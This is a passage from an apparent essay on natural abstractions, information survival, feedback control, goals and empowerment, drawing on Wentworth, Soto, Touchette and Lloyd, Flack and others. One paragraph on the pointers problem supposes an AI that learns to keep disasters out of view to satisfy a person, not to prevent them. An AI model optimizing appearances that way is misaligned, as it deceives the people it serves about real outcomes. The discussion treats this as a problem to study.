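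## Whether the observer decides what counts as lost

In Jansma and Hoel's loops, the position becomes unpredictable because the agent sets it once and leaves it alone. An agent that kept checking and correcting the position could preserve its choice for longer, and an observer with better instruments might read a trace that is lost to others. So it is unclear whether the line between predictable and dissipated consequences depends on physics or on the observer.

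### What loss depends on

One argument that the observer decides what counts as lost is that some observers are more precise than others. On the billiard table, a player with much better aim can predict the ball's direction for a few more collisions than another player can. During those extra collisions, the direction is predictable for the first player but dissipated for the second.

What counts as lost also depends on which macrostates an observer's senses can distinguish. Suppose an observer of the valve-and-puff model has an instrument that shows only whether the two bits match. The reading changes whenever exactly one bit flips, which happens with probability 0.101 per step. After ten steps, the reading carries 0.008 bits of information about what the agent did. The valve still carries 0.92 bits, but for this observer every consequence has dissipated.

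Computing power makes a similar difference, since someone who could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds could read the encrypted text from the earlier example. Observers also differ in what they want to predict. In the town with three kinds of weather, predicting sun requires finer distinctions than predicting rain.

All four points are hard to deny. The dispute is about how different the observers' variables will be as a result.

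### Pressure and the position of one molecule

In a discussion with Wentworth in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) suggested that pressure is a useful abstraction because people care about large-scale patterns, and that it would not be useful to someone who cared about the exact position of one particle.

Wentworth replied that pressure would still be natural for that person. The particle's position is part of the later microstate, and pressure, temperature and volume summarize almost everything that observations of limited precision reveal about that microstate. For example, the best forecast for a nitrogen molecule a minute from now is that it is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, which depends only on the box. The best forecast of its speed depends only on the temperature, and at 20 °C the average is about 470 meters per second. Someone who wants to predict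 an unusual quantity therefore still ends up using the usual variables. The exception Wentworth mentioned is someone who wants only the tenth binary digit of the position, which no summary can help predict better than a coin flip would.

Soto objected that pressure and the particle's position group the microstates in unrelated ways, so tracking one doesn't help with the other. Wentworth answered that people can't freely choose which macrostates to track. Their observations determine what they can distinguish, and they can only choose to discard some of those distinctions. Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer, because someone with different senses would start from different distinctions and might arrive at a different summary, and Wentworth agreed.

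They differed more about whether this matters. Wentworth compared some goals to a board game in which the players learn how to win only near the end. Until then, a good player gathers resources, information and general-purpose tools, and so tracks many variables. He expects agents with such goals to be able to learn almost any natural abstraction when they need it. Soto added that agents can extend their senses, as people did by building thermal cameras to detect infrared light. In the valve-and-puff model, the observer who sees only matches could build a second instrument to read the puff. Together, the two readings reveal the valve's position and raise the surviving information from 0.008 bits to about 0.93.

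This is a good answer for agents that can build instruments and have a reason to. Soto expected such agents' starting point to make little difference in the end, but wanted quantitative arguments for this.

### Two programs on the same grid

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when minds share abstractions, it is almost entirely because they have similar senses, environments, physical constraints and goals. To isolate the effect of goals, it describes a game on a 6-by-6 grid of pixels, each black or white. A program sees the whole grid, moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it.

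One program scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another scores points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the inner 4-by-4 square. If both programs have to be short, the first will probably use the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle".

The game is an awkward case for the survival proposal because nothing in it dissipates. A flipped pixel stays flipped until the program flips it again, so all 36 bits survive and survival gives no reason to prefer either grouping. The two target patterns agree on 18 pixels and disagree on 18, so in a random arrangement the two scores are uncorrelated.

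Wentworth replied that minds do need mostly the same environment, but that their senses, constraints and goals can differ. He said that if minds with such differences failed to converge, that would count against his hypothesis. But he added that the goals must reward fairly general abilities and the agents must acquire them. Narrower agents use only some of the natural abstractions, though he expects them to choose from the same discrete set.

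The pixel programs need no general abilities, so their disagreement is unsurprising on this account. Another commenter suggested putting both programs on the same board, where each would have to learn the other's categories to predict its moves. The programs would then share concepts, but these would come from the programs' goals, not from the grid.

*Abstractions are not Natural* warns that, with enough conditions added, the hypothesis reduces to the claim that identical minds have identical concepts. Wentworth's version is stronger than that, but it excludes agents with narrow goals.

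### Why many observers still agree

In *Why does generalization work* (2024), Soto argues that people can both die from pressure and track it easily because they are themselves large-scale patterns. Soto considers it circular to call pressure important on the grounds that it predicts other things people already track or care about. Soto also wonders whether a universe that looks random to us could contain creatures made of other patterns, who would find it full of regularities.

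One reply is that most ways of grouping microstates could not support a creature. Its parts have to interact, no influence travels faster than light, and information fades as it passes through many interactions. A creature therefore needs a body and memory built from variables that last and can affect their neighbors. This restricts which observers can exist, without assuming what they want.

Unnatural groupings are also harder to use. A commenter on Soto's essay imagined someone who assigns wavelengths of light to colors at random. If "red" is everything from 600 to 800 nanometers in a spectrum that starts at 400, an observer needs only one bit to tell whether light is red. If "red" is a random half of the 400 one-nanometer bands, the observer has to identify the band, which takes about 8.6 bits. Wentworth makes a similar argument about reasoning. An agent can simulate every detail with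 an enormous amount of computation, or use a poor summary and get wrong answers, but he expects that an agent will use natural abstractions if it reasons correctly with little computation.

Another reader mentioned Dennett's example of the center of the US population. Anyone can define such a point, but little else depends on it, whereas pressure affects many things. Soto answered that counting affected things can't distinguish the two, because for any macrostate one can construct as many others that depend on it. Soto is right if every possible macrostate counts equally. Pressure has an advantage only if we count just the macrostates that some realistic observer could read or use.

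For a gas, that class of observers is still very wide. It includes anyone whose instruments average over many molecules, who looks ahead much further than the time between collisions, and who has limited memory and computing power. Thermometers, lungs and sails all respond to such averages. The class must exclude observers who can follow single molecules between collisions, who know a code that makes apparent noise readable, or who have unlimited computing power and so don't need summaries. It must also exclude agents with goals as narrow as those of the pixel programs. Finally, it excludes agents that act again after seeing what happened, which include nearly every animal and many machines.

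### Looking and correcting

So far, the agent in the valve-and-puff model has used open-loop control, meaning it follows a plan fixed in advance. In closed-loop control, an agent uses what it observes along the way to correct its actions.

Suppose the agent checks the puff at every step and restores the direction it originally chose. Just before each correction, the puff has had only one chance to flip, so someone who looks at it then can guess the agent's choice correctly 90% of the time. The puff carries 0.53 bits about the choice after ten steps, compared with 0.008 without correction, and the same 0.53 bits after a million steps.

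This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the agent's memory is part of the state of the world. The memory holds the choice and keeps copying it into the puff. If the agent forgets the choice, the trace soon disappears.

Whether the agent has to look depends on its controls. If it can set the direction outright, it can do so at every step without looking. If it has only a button that reverses the puff, it needs to know when to press it. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, use such a button to illustrate a general limit:

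ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

The left side is how much closed-loop control reduces the system's entropy. ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without observation, and I(X;C) is the information the controller C has gathered about the system's state X. Each bit of information therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* adds that ΔH_open must be the largest reduction over all starting distributions, because a controller that has made an observation acts on a different distribution from one that hasn't.

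For the button, ΔH_open is zero, because reversing the puff only swaps its two states. After one step of accidents, an agent that knows its original choice has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the puff. To remove that uncertainty, it has to gather at least 0.47 bits at every step.

Touchette and Lloyd also point out that control obeys the second law of thermodynamics. If a controller that is initially uncorrelated with a system lowers the system's entropy, the entropy of the controller and the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so preserving one consequence creates dissipated consequences elsewhere.

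### How fast an agent has to look

The puff's errors are limited to two directions, but in an unstable system, such as a broom balanced on a hand, a small error keeps growing. For linear systems, the data-rate theorem gives the minimum flow of information needed to prevent that growth.

A linear system has separate modes, each of which multiplies a disturbance by a factor λ at every step. To stabilize the system, the controller must receive information at a rate of

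R > Σ log₂|λ| bits per step,

where the sum includes only the unstable modes, those with |λ| greater than 1. Nair, Evans and colleagues, in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, explain the formula in terms of volume. At each step, the region of possible states expands by the product of the unstable factors. A message of R bits divides it into at most 2ᴿ pieces and identifies the right one. The uncertainty shrinks only if the division outpaces the expansion.

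For example, suppose a system has modes with factors 3, 1.5 and 0.5. Disturbances in the last mode die out by themselves, and the other two require log₂ 3 + log₂ 1.5 ≈ 2.17 bits per step. If the controller receives only 2 bits per step, no method of encoding or control can stabilize the system.

A scheme in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) illustrates that a single bit can be enough in a milder case. Suppose a state starts between −4 and 4. At each step it is multiplied by 1.5, and then a disturbance moves it by up to 1 in either direction. The sensor reports only whether the state is positive or negative.

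1. If the report is "positive", the state is between 0 and 4.
2. Growth by a factor of 1.5 makes that range 0 to 6.
3. The controller subtracts 3, so the range becomes −3 to 3.
4. The disturbance widens it to −4 to 4, where it began.

After a negative report, the controller takes the mirror image of these steps, so it can continue forever. Without any reports, the range would be more than 57 times as wide after ten steps. Kostina and colleagues proved that one bit per step is enough for any factor of at least 1 and less than 2, even if disturbances are occasionally huge. Their controller sometimes uses its bit to check whether the state has escaped and, if so, searches ever larger ranges until it finds the state.

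*Control Capacity* (2017) represents the state as a stack of binary digits that rises at each step, bringing unknown digits into view. This is like the row of digits that slid past a window in the earlier model of chaos, but here a controller can read the new digits as they appear and cancel them before they grow large.

Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, studied links whose data rate varies at random. If a link drops messages too often, the system's average squared error grows without limit, however much information the messages that get through carry.

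Nair and colleagues proved that the formula also holds for smooth nonlinear systems near a chosen target state, with the growth factors taken at that state. But *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) emphasizes that holding a nonlinear system near a point, keeping it within a region and stabilizing it from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) also warns that a measured rate of expansion is not necessarily the threshold for control. For example, after a fault, a machine may remain predictable while following the wrong path.

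Where the theorem applies, it gives how many bits per step an agent needs to preserve a variable, but it doesn't determine whether the variable is worth preserving. Suppose three independent modes each grow by a factor of 4 per step, so each needs slightly more than 2 bits per step. An agent that receives 5 bits per step can preserve any two of them but not all three, and the physics is the same whichever two it chooses.

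Control can also produce a coarse-graining once a goal is fixed. In *Minimal Information Control Invariance via Vector Quantization*, Yuceel, Tchalakov and Mitra (2026) looked for the smallest set of control signals that would keep a quadrotor drone within a safe region. Their method groups states for which the same signal works, so the sensors only have to identify the group. In a 12-dimensional model of the drone, it needed 157 times fewer signals than a uniform grid. These groups are abstractions suited to an agent's actions, but they depend on the safe region, which the designers chose.

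### Steering chaos with small corrections

With closed-loop control, an agent can even use chaos to its advantage. A chaotic system typically passes close to many repeating paths without staying on any of them. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to keep the system on one of these paths by slightly changing an adjustable setting. The controller waits until the system comes near the chosen path, then adjusts the setting so that the next state falls on a line along which the system approaches the path by itself.

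The logistic map, a standard example of chaos, shows the arithmetic in one dimension:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ).

With r = 3.9, a state at about 0.7436 stays there, but any small error changes sign and grows 1.9-fold at each step. An error of 0.001 spreads across much of the range in about ten steps. But if x is 0.001 too high, raising r to 3.91 for one step brings the next value back to 0.7436. The controller repeats this kind of correction whenever a new error appears.

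If the controller may change r by no more than 0.01, it has to wait until x comes within about 0.001 of the target, which typically takes hundreds of steps. Ott and colleagues found that the wait was longer when the permitted change was smaller. In their simulations with noise, the system stayed near its target most of the time, but rare large disturbances knocked it away and the controller had to wait again.

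Small changes can select among many very different motions in a chaotic system, whereas they usually alter a stable repeating motion only slightly. Later in 1990, experimenters used the method to switch a physical system between two repeating paths at will. Sensitivity to small changes therefore gives a series of later actions unusual influence, even though it erases the trace of one early action.

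This influence still requires information. Touchette and Lloyd apply their limit to the logistic map and find that the controller must gather at least as many bits per step as chaos adds. In this example, the minimum near the target is log₂ 1.9, or about 0.93 bits. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies a similar analysis to control at a wall meant to reduce drag in a turbulent flow.

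### Variables that agents keep in place

People also preserve consequences by making accidents less frequent, as a lock does for the contents of a house. Records and repairs instead let someone notice an error and undo it.

Suppose a land register shows which of two families owns a field, and each copy has a 1% chance per year of switching to the wrong family. After 100 years, a single copy contains only 0.01 bits of information about the original owner. Now suppose clerks keep three copies and check them every year, correcting any copy that disagrees with the other two. They don't need to remember the original owner to do this, but they do have to keep checking. An error survives the check only if at least two copies fail in the same year, which has about a 0.03% chance of happening, so after 100 years the register still contains 0.81 bits.

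Animals can create lasting variables together. *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems* (Flack, 2012) reviews research on a captive group of pigtailed macaques with 48 socially mature members. The result of a fight depends partly on temporary conditions, such as fatigue or the presence of allies. When one monkey has lost to another often enough, it begins to bare its teeth silently at the other during peaceful encounters. Flack interprets this signal as an agreement to yield in future conflicts.

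Over the study period, 761 pairs fought, and the result changed from one fight to the next 292 times. Of the 704 pairs that exchanged peaceful signals, only two reversed the direction of the signal in four months. One signal therefore predicts the next fight better than any single earlier fight does. The signal also helps preserve the relationship it summarizes, because the two monkeys fight less afterward and have fewer chances to reverse it. Some fights continue, so a real change in strength can eventually become visible.

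Together, the signals form a power structure for the whole group. Flack defines a monkey's power as how much the group agrees that it can win fights, which depends on how many signals it receives and how many monkeys send them. A few monkeys have so much power that nobody challenges them when they break up fights. This policing makes social contact less risky on average and helps the group maintain its wider network of relationships.

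Flack (2017), in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, calls this endogenous coarse-graining, because the monkeys themselves, rather than a scientist, summarize the fights. They then don't have to remember every fight. As they come to agree about who is powerful, their behavior makes the power structure more predictable. Wentworth's gas has no comparable feedback, since molecules don't estimate the temperature and change their behavior to match it.

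### Does the definition become circular?

When an agent makes corrections, its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) affects which variables survive, and therefore its abstractions. The policy also depends on the abstractions, because an agent can't respond to a variable it doesn't track.

The valve-and-puff model has two consistent solutions. An agent that tracks the puff can keep correcting it, so the trace survives and the puff belongs on the agent's list, while an agent that ignores the puff loses the trace, so the puff doesn't belong there. Which solution the agent reaches can depend on how far ahead it first looks. If it starts by looking one step ahead, the puff seems worth tracking, and once the agent starts correcting it, the puff survives at every later horizon. If the agent starts by looking ten steps ahead, it drops the puff and may never discover that correction could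 have preserved it.

One could avoid the circularity by counting only the consequences that persist under open-loop control. The list would no longer depend on the agent's corrections, but it would leave out much that agents need. For example, a car holds its position in its lane for only a few seconds after the driver stops steering.

The circle is less of a problem for many social variables. The power structure of the macaque group depends on everyone's signals and changes slowly, so one monkey can usually treat it as given. This is less safe for a monkey with enough power to change the structure. In the weaker form of feedback that Flack describes, some members adjust to their estimates of a group property even if those estimates are wrong. Their shared beliefs could then help maintain a pattern that would disappear if they believed something else.

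A more general solution is to ask what an agent could preserve, whatever it actually does. In control theory, for example, a set of states is controlled invariant if, from every state in the set, some control keeps the system inside it forever (*Recurrence of Nonlinear Control Systems*, 2023). Similarly, a variable could count as an abstraction if some policy would keep the agent's choice readable in it, given the agent's sensors, controls and data rate. Both the valve and the puff would then count, whichever the agent tracks.

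This definition isn't circular, but it produces a much longer list. Someone could keep almost any pebble on a beach in place by guarding it, so the position of each pebble would count. The list can also include variables that can't all be preserved together, because preserving one can leave too little information to preserve another. The agent with 5 bits per step can't preserve all three modes when each needs more than 2 bits, but the definition includes all three, so the agent still has to decide which one to give up.

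## Which variables a goal can be defined over

An agent that can preserve only two of three variables needs a goal to decide which one to give up. Under the survival proposal, that goal would also be defined in terms of lasting consequences. Goals need some restriction, because otherwise almost any behavior counts as pursuing a goal.

### Any behavior maximizes something

A utility function assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. An agent maximizes expected utility if it always chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Coherence arguments are the usual reasons for describing capable agents this way. For example, if someone will pay a penny each time to swap a cherry for a banana, the banana for an apple, and the apple for a cherry, they end up with a cherry again and three cents less. An agent that avoids such cycles and treats probabilities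 consistently acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that this rules out very little if an outcome can be a whole history. The fruit trader may prefer histories with a lot of trading. More generally, for any rule of behavior, let U(h, a) be 1 if the rule prescribes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the rule gets the highest possible utility at every step. By Shah's reasoning, even a rock's behavior maximizes some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with a creature that only twitches, though it argues that coherence still pushes agents toward having goals.

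Even a utility function defined only over final microstates can single out one history, because different pasts always lead to different microstates in an isolated classical system. A utility function over a few macrostates usually can't single out one history.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, exclude rocks in another way. They note that anything counts as an agent with a constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same number. This description makes no false predictions because it predicts nothing. They call an agent non-trivial if some change in how the rest of the world works would change its behavior. Someone who opens a heater valve to get warm would close it if a plumber had reversed the valve, whereas a rock would behave the same either way. But this test doesn't identify what the person wants, because a constant utility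 function still fits anyone who passes it.

### Optimization at a distance

Wentworth counts something as an agent only if it optimizes things far away from itself, which he calls optimization at a distance. As in the Telephone Theorem, "far away" means that many intermediate steps lie between the agent and what it optimizes. If you are planning a party, the steps are the states of the world between today's phone calls and the party. A rock in the corner of a room is not an agent by this definition because the room would be much the same without it, whereas a person who enters a messy room may leave it clean.

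Wentworth compares an agent to a phased array, a field of small antennas whose waves add up to one strong beam. The agent coordinates many small actions so that their effects add up at a distance.

The idea also changes what counts as an action. In the usual model, a boundary surrounds the agent, influences that cross it outward are actions, and those that cross it inward are observations. If the boundary is a person's skin and hair, every collision between a hair and an air molecule counts as an action or an observation. Where the boundary should be is also unclear, since drivers often identify with their cars. Wentworth instead defines actions and observations as the information that is preserved between the agent and the distant things it optimizes. This leaves out the collisions, except for their contribution to quantities such as temperature.

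The exact position of the boundary then matters less. In the valve-and-puff model, the valve keeps most of its information about the agent's choice through the first ten steps, so for a goal about step 100, "the agent opened the valve" describes the action almost equally well wherever one draws the boundary within those ten steps.

One reader worried that this definition gives the agent the right concepts from the start, because the agent's observations already consist of the surviving summary. The reader also thought that telling a person from a rock was the easy part. A clumsy agent may have little effect on its target, so an observer who sees only the results may mistake incompetence for a lack of goals.

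Wentworth also considered an objection based on dynamic programming, a method that works backward from later outcomes to value earlier choices. Any goal u about a distant variable X is equivalent to a goal about the agent's own actions,

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)],

where do(A) means that the agent performs action A. For example, suppose an agent gets 1 unit of utility if the valve is open at step 100 and 0 if it is closed. This is equivalent to valuing the act of opening it at 0.909 and the act of closing it at 0.091. Optimizing at a distance is therefore always also optimizing nearby, which even a rock does.

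Wentworth replied that the reverse doesn't always hold, so optimizing at a distance can still be a real restriction. In the valve-and-puff model, it is a restriction only if we also limit how large utilities can be. If an agent values sending the puff right at 1 unit and left at 0, a goal about the puff's direction at step 100 can produce exactly the same preference, but only if right is worth about 4.9 billion units more than left. Wentworth acknowledged that he had only answered the objection and had not yet shown that some systems optimize at a distance while others don't.

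Wentworth's *Distributed Decisions* extends the idea to agents whose parts are far apart. If station 13 of an assembly line in Shenzhen starts to spend 10 cents more on each item, a cashier in New York has to charge about 10 cents more, but the cashier doesn't need to know what happens at the station. Only a few quantities, such as money spent and items made, link such distant decisions.

A reader of the same essay objected that actions don't seem to survive. People in the distant future may see a house without being able to tell which actions built it, and eventually the house will be gone too. Wentworth replied that he shared most of the reader's confusions and did not yet have a precise account of the scales of time and distance over which a summary has to last, or of what makes part of it an action instead of an observation.

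### The argument from survival to goals

The case for defining goals over surviving variables has four steps:

1. An agent's choice can make a difference to a distant variable only if some information about the choice reaches it.
2. If very little information reaches the variable, then for any goal about it, all the agent's options have nearly the same expected utility.
3. Differences that small can't guide action.
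4. So a goal about distant variables can guide action only if it depends on variables where information about the choice survives.

Information theory supports the second step. Suppose an agent is equally likely to take either of two actions, and a later variable carries I bits of information about which one it took. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest utilities the goal assigns to that variable. Then the expected utilities of the two actions differ by at most

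R√(2 ln 2 × I) ≈ 1.18 R√I.

This is because the difference is at most R times the largest change the action makes to the probability of any event, and with I bits of information, that change is at most 1.18√I.

For a single bit in the valve-and-puff model, the decay formula gives a difference of exactly (1 − 2p)ⁿ × R, so the difference shrinks more slowly than the information does.

The third step also depends on how much utility the agent must give up to act and how much is at stake. Suppose a bit is in the wrong position and the agent can reverse it by giving up 1 unit of utility. The table shows how large R must be to make the reversal worthwhile.

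| Steps until the outcome | Puff (p = 0.1) | Valve (p = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.3 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 4.9 billion | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 10⁹⁷ | 7.4 |

Large enough stakes can therefore make a nearly dissipated consequence matter again. If the puff's direction at step 100 would decide whether ten billion people live, turning it the right way would save about two lives on average. If the agent gives up nothing by turning it, any difference in the expected outcome is enough to choose between directions.

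An agent can rarely use such small differences in practice because it doesn't know the probabilities accurately enough. If its estimate of how the puff affects the outcome could be off by one part in a billion, it can't tell whether a difference of two parts in ten billion favors left or right. The argument works well when the stakes are moderate and the errors are realistic, but physics alone doesn't determine how small a trace an agent can ignore.

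### Do unpredictable effects cancel out?

The argument is about expected results, but the actual results of two actions may differ greatly even if nobody can predict how. The philosopher James Lenman used this fact against consequentialism, the view that the consequences of an act determine whether it is right. Even a trivial act can change who is conceived and therefore who lives centuries later. Lenman argued that because we know almost nothing about most consequences of our acts, consequentialism can't guide us.

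An action's unpredictable effects generally don't cancel out. Suppose a kind act does 1 unit of foreseeable good and also changes a million later events, each equally likely to become better or worse by 1 unit. These changes typically add up to about 1,000 units in one direction or the other, so the act makes the world better only about 50.04% of the time. Its expected benefit is still 1 unit, because the unpredictable effects have an expected total of zero.

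In *Cluelessness*, Greaves defends this kind of reasoning for what she calls simple cases. Helping an old lady across the road might eventually lead to an additional murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but not helping her might do the same, and neither story is more plausible than the other. This reasoning applies the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favor any of them.

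When the effects of an action pass through a chaotic system, mixing makes the probability of any later macrostate nearly the same whichever action the agent takes. The argument therefore doesn't depend on matching every story about the effects with its opposite. It does require a probability distribution over the details the agent can't see, but a wide range of distributions gives the same result. The agent then has no reason to prefer either action for its remote effects, even if it dislikes risk.

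In complex cases, the agent has specific reasons to expect lasting effects in opposite directions and doesn't know how to weigh them. A new dam, for example, may improve harvests for generations but also force people to move and cause disputes with a neighboring country. Greaves holds that the principle of indifference doesn't apply here. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than Greaves believes. Even helping the old lady might have a systematic effect, such as making bystanders more helpful.

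Complex cases are a problem for the survival argument because the trace may survive. With an unmarked heater valve, for example, you may know that turning it will change the temperature for hours, but not whether the room will get warmer or colder. If the two are equally likely and the changes would be the same size, turning the valve has no effect on the expected temperature, just as a wingbeat has no effect on the expected number of tornadoes. But you can find out what the valve does by trying it once, whereas no practical experiment would reveal what one wingbeat will do. A goal about the temperature therefore gives you a reason to investigate the valve, even before it gives you a reason to turn it either way.

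### Goals about the past, the truth and experience

No present action can change whether someone's great-grandmother was happy, so a goal about her happiness ranks all actions equally. But a goal of keeping a promise to a friend who has died can rank your options, because whether you keep the promise depends directly on what you do now, even if nobody will be able to tell a century later. The same is true of a rule against lying. Optimization at a distance excludes such goals when they concern only the agent's own conduct, so it rules out rocks but also leaves out part of ordinary morality.

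Some goals are about having true beliefs. A historian can't change whether an ancient battle took place, but can change whether their belief about it is correct. If the battle is equally likely to have happened or not, and a surviving record is right 90% of the time, consulting the record raises the historian's chance of being right from 50% to 90%. If every trace of the battle has disappeared, no research will help. This goal therefore depends on surviving information about the battle, not about the historian's action.

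Goals about experience often concern things that don't last. The pleasure of a meal may be over within an hour and leave no readable trace a year later, but people choose meals for pleasure because they can predict it when they order. The effect of the choice only has to last until the experience occurs.

Judging outcomes only by what remains at some late date has a serious problem. If a prisoner suffers for a day in a sealed cell and then dies, and ten years later nobody can find any trace of what happened, a goal defined only over variables that survive for ten years would give that day of suffering no weight. The goal also has to include what happens along the way, and how quickly a moment's traces fade doesn't determine whether it counts.

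### What an agent pursues and what it values

Other values may never affect anyone's actions. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth writes that he values the happiness of people he will never meet. Because he can't significantly affect these people, nobody can learn from his choices how much he cares about them. A person may also hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out whether this is true. The survival argument correctly implies that such values won't guide action, but it doesn't follow that the person lacks them. These values could become goals if a way to help appeared.

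People also care about how things really are, not just how they appear. If a goal depends only on what someone can observe, hiding a disaster satisfies it as well as preventing one. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks this world as highly as a similar one without the genocide. The person ranks worlds lower when the pictures include news photographs of mass graves, so the AI may conclude that the person mainly wants genocides to stay out of the news.

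A goal is hard to define over the real world because human values depend on latent variables. People infer the existence of trees, cars and other people's feelings from what they see and hear, and some of the things they infer may not exist. For example, someone might value the happiness of ghosts. An AI trying to help this person may make wrong predictions if it uses their model of the world, but a better model may contain nothing that corresponds to a ghost. The pointers problem, as Wentworth calls it, is to determine which things in the world, if any, the variables in a person's model refer to.

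Natural latents offer a partial answer. You can learn something about other trees by looking at one, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognize the pattern. If "tree" is a natural latent for both the person and the alien, and they make the same predictions about the relevant observations, the translation theorem guarantees that the alien's model contains the information in the person's concept. Whether information survives may therefore be more useful for working out what people's values refer to than for choosing those values.

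### Lasting variables that matter to nobody

Survival also picks out far more variables than anyone cares about. Some of them are beyond an agent's control. *Distributed Decisions* mentions that someone could learn facts about concrete from a store's walls that also apply to a distant factory's walls, though no cashier's decision changes those facts. Others are controllable but trivial. A line that a hiker scratches on a boulder may outlast the effects of everything else the hiker does that day.

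How much of an action's effect survives can't separate important variables from trivial ones. In the formula for the difference in expected utility, (1 − 2p)ⁿ × R, the first factor measures how much of the effect remains, and R measures how much the agent cares about the result. A valve that heats a hospital and one that heats an empty shed can have the same flip probability p, so the effects of setting them fade at the same rate. They then differ only in R, which comes from the agent's goal.

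Lange and Kording (2025) argue in *Causality in the human niche* that a causal model may depend on an agent's goals and perspective. When a vase breaks, most people want to know that the cat knocked it off the shelf, not how cracks spread through the material. They note that human goals are coarse-grained, which is one reason people group events coarsely in space and time. On this view, goals help determine which variables an agent uses, whereas the survival proposal is an attempt to derive the goals from the variables.

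### Grouping states by prediction or by value

Even an agent that already has a goal can go wrong if it chooses its variables by how predictable they are. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) gives an example with a starting state, two middle states A and B, and a rewarding state G. From the start, the agent moves to A or B with equal probability. In A, one action has a small chance of leading to G, and in B, the other action does. Every other move leads to A or B at random. Once the agent reaches G, it stays there and collects a reward at every step until the episode ends.

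Suppose the agent chooses between two descriptions by how well each predicts its own next label. If the description distinguishes A from B, the next label is nearly a fair coin flip at every step until the agent reaches G. If it merges them, predicting "A or B again" is almost always right. Kandemir and Çelikok proved that, with enough data, the merged description scores higher whatever the agent does.

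But the merged description doesn't show which action to take. Each episode lasts 27 steps, and the correct action has a 1% chance of leading to G each time the agent takes it. An agent that distinguishes A from B spends an average of 3.0 steps per episode in G, compared with about 1.6 for an agent that merges them.

More experience doesn't correct the mistake, because as long as the agent acts on the merged label, the labels it sees follow exactly the kind of process that the merged description specifies. Using the correct action in each state would give the agent a 1% chance of reaching G at each step instead of an average of 0.5%, but it can't do this without telling A from B. Grouping sunny and cloudy days as "dry" had a similar fault once people could seed clouds, because seeding affected only the cloudy days.

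The example also shows that a goal about a lasting variable can require an agent to track variables that don't last. The survival proposal, which keeps only the surviving consequences of an agent's actions, would keep G because reaching it is permanent within an episode. But it would discard the distinction between A and B, because until the agent reaches G, whether it is in A or B is decided afresh at each step and carries no information about its past actions. The agent needs that distinction to reach G efficiently.

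Measuring mutual information instead of prediction accuracy helps somewhat. Kandemir and Çelikok show that merging states never increases the information that the present label and action give about the next label. If the agent uses both actions equally often in A and B, keeping the two states separate adds about 0.005 bits per step. An agent that ignored such small amounts would still discard the distinction, even though it nearly doubles the reward. Kandemir and Çelikok know of no guarantee that choosing a description by mutual information leads to good decisions.

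Grouping states by value avoids the problem. An existing algorithm, GOLF, evaluates every description by how well it predicts the same quantity, the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. The same action has a different value in A than in B, which favors keeping them separate. GOLF's total loss compared with the best possible behavior grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, whereas the agent that relies on predicting its own labels eventually loses about the same amount in every episode.

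Value-based grouping can't supply the goal, because the algorithm needs the rewards before it can calculate any values. Two states that are equivalent for one goal may differ for another, so the agent may have to regroup them when its goal changes. GOLF can do this by recalculating the rewards for all its past experience, provided the new rewards depend only on distinctions that the correct description keeps.

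Kandemir and Çelikok found a related trade-off in how agents explore. When the goal was fixed, exploring to gain information brought no better guarantee than exploring to estimate the value of actions. But when an opponent could choose new goals after seeing the agent's data, a leading value-based method could get stuck on bad actions. A suitably scaled information-based method kept learning because its uncertainty estimates were valid for every goal.

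## Which variables power can be measured over

An agent that may be given a new goal at any time has a reason to keep its options open. Measures of power are meant to count those options without specifying a goal. The difficulty, as with goals, is that someone must first decide which outcomes count as different.

### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, asked what sugar does for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Their answer was that each brings more options. Counting an agent's possible actions would not capture this, because different actions can have the same result. They instead defined empowerment as the channel capacity from an agent's actions A to the later state of its sensors S:

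𝔈 = max I(A;S), over all ways of choosing A.

If the agent in the valve-and-puff model can read both bits, it has 2 bits of empowerment over them when it sets them. Ten steps later it has 0.93 bits, nearly all from the valve. Empowerment therefore leaves out dissipated effects without anyone having to list them.

The discount works here because the agent acts only once. In the definition Klyubin and colleagues use, the agent acts at every step up to the horizon and reads its sensors just after the last action. An agent that could set both bits at every step would have 1.52 bits of power at any horizon, because only its last setting would matter and that setting would have gone through one round of accidents. A long horizon then gives the agent more time to act but doesn't test whether the effects last. Measuring lasting influence requires a gap between the last action and the reading.

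Duplicate actions don't lower empowerment, just as duplicate states didn't lower the capacity of the 1,000-state chain. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same outcome, still has 1 bit of empowerment.

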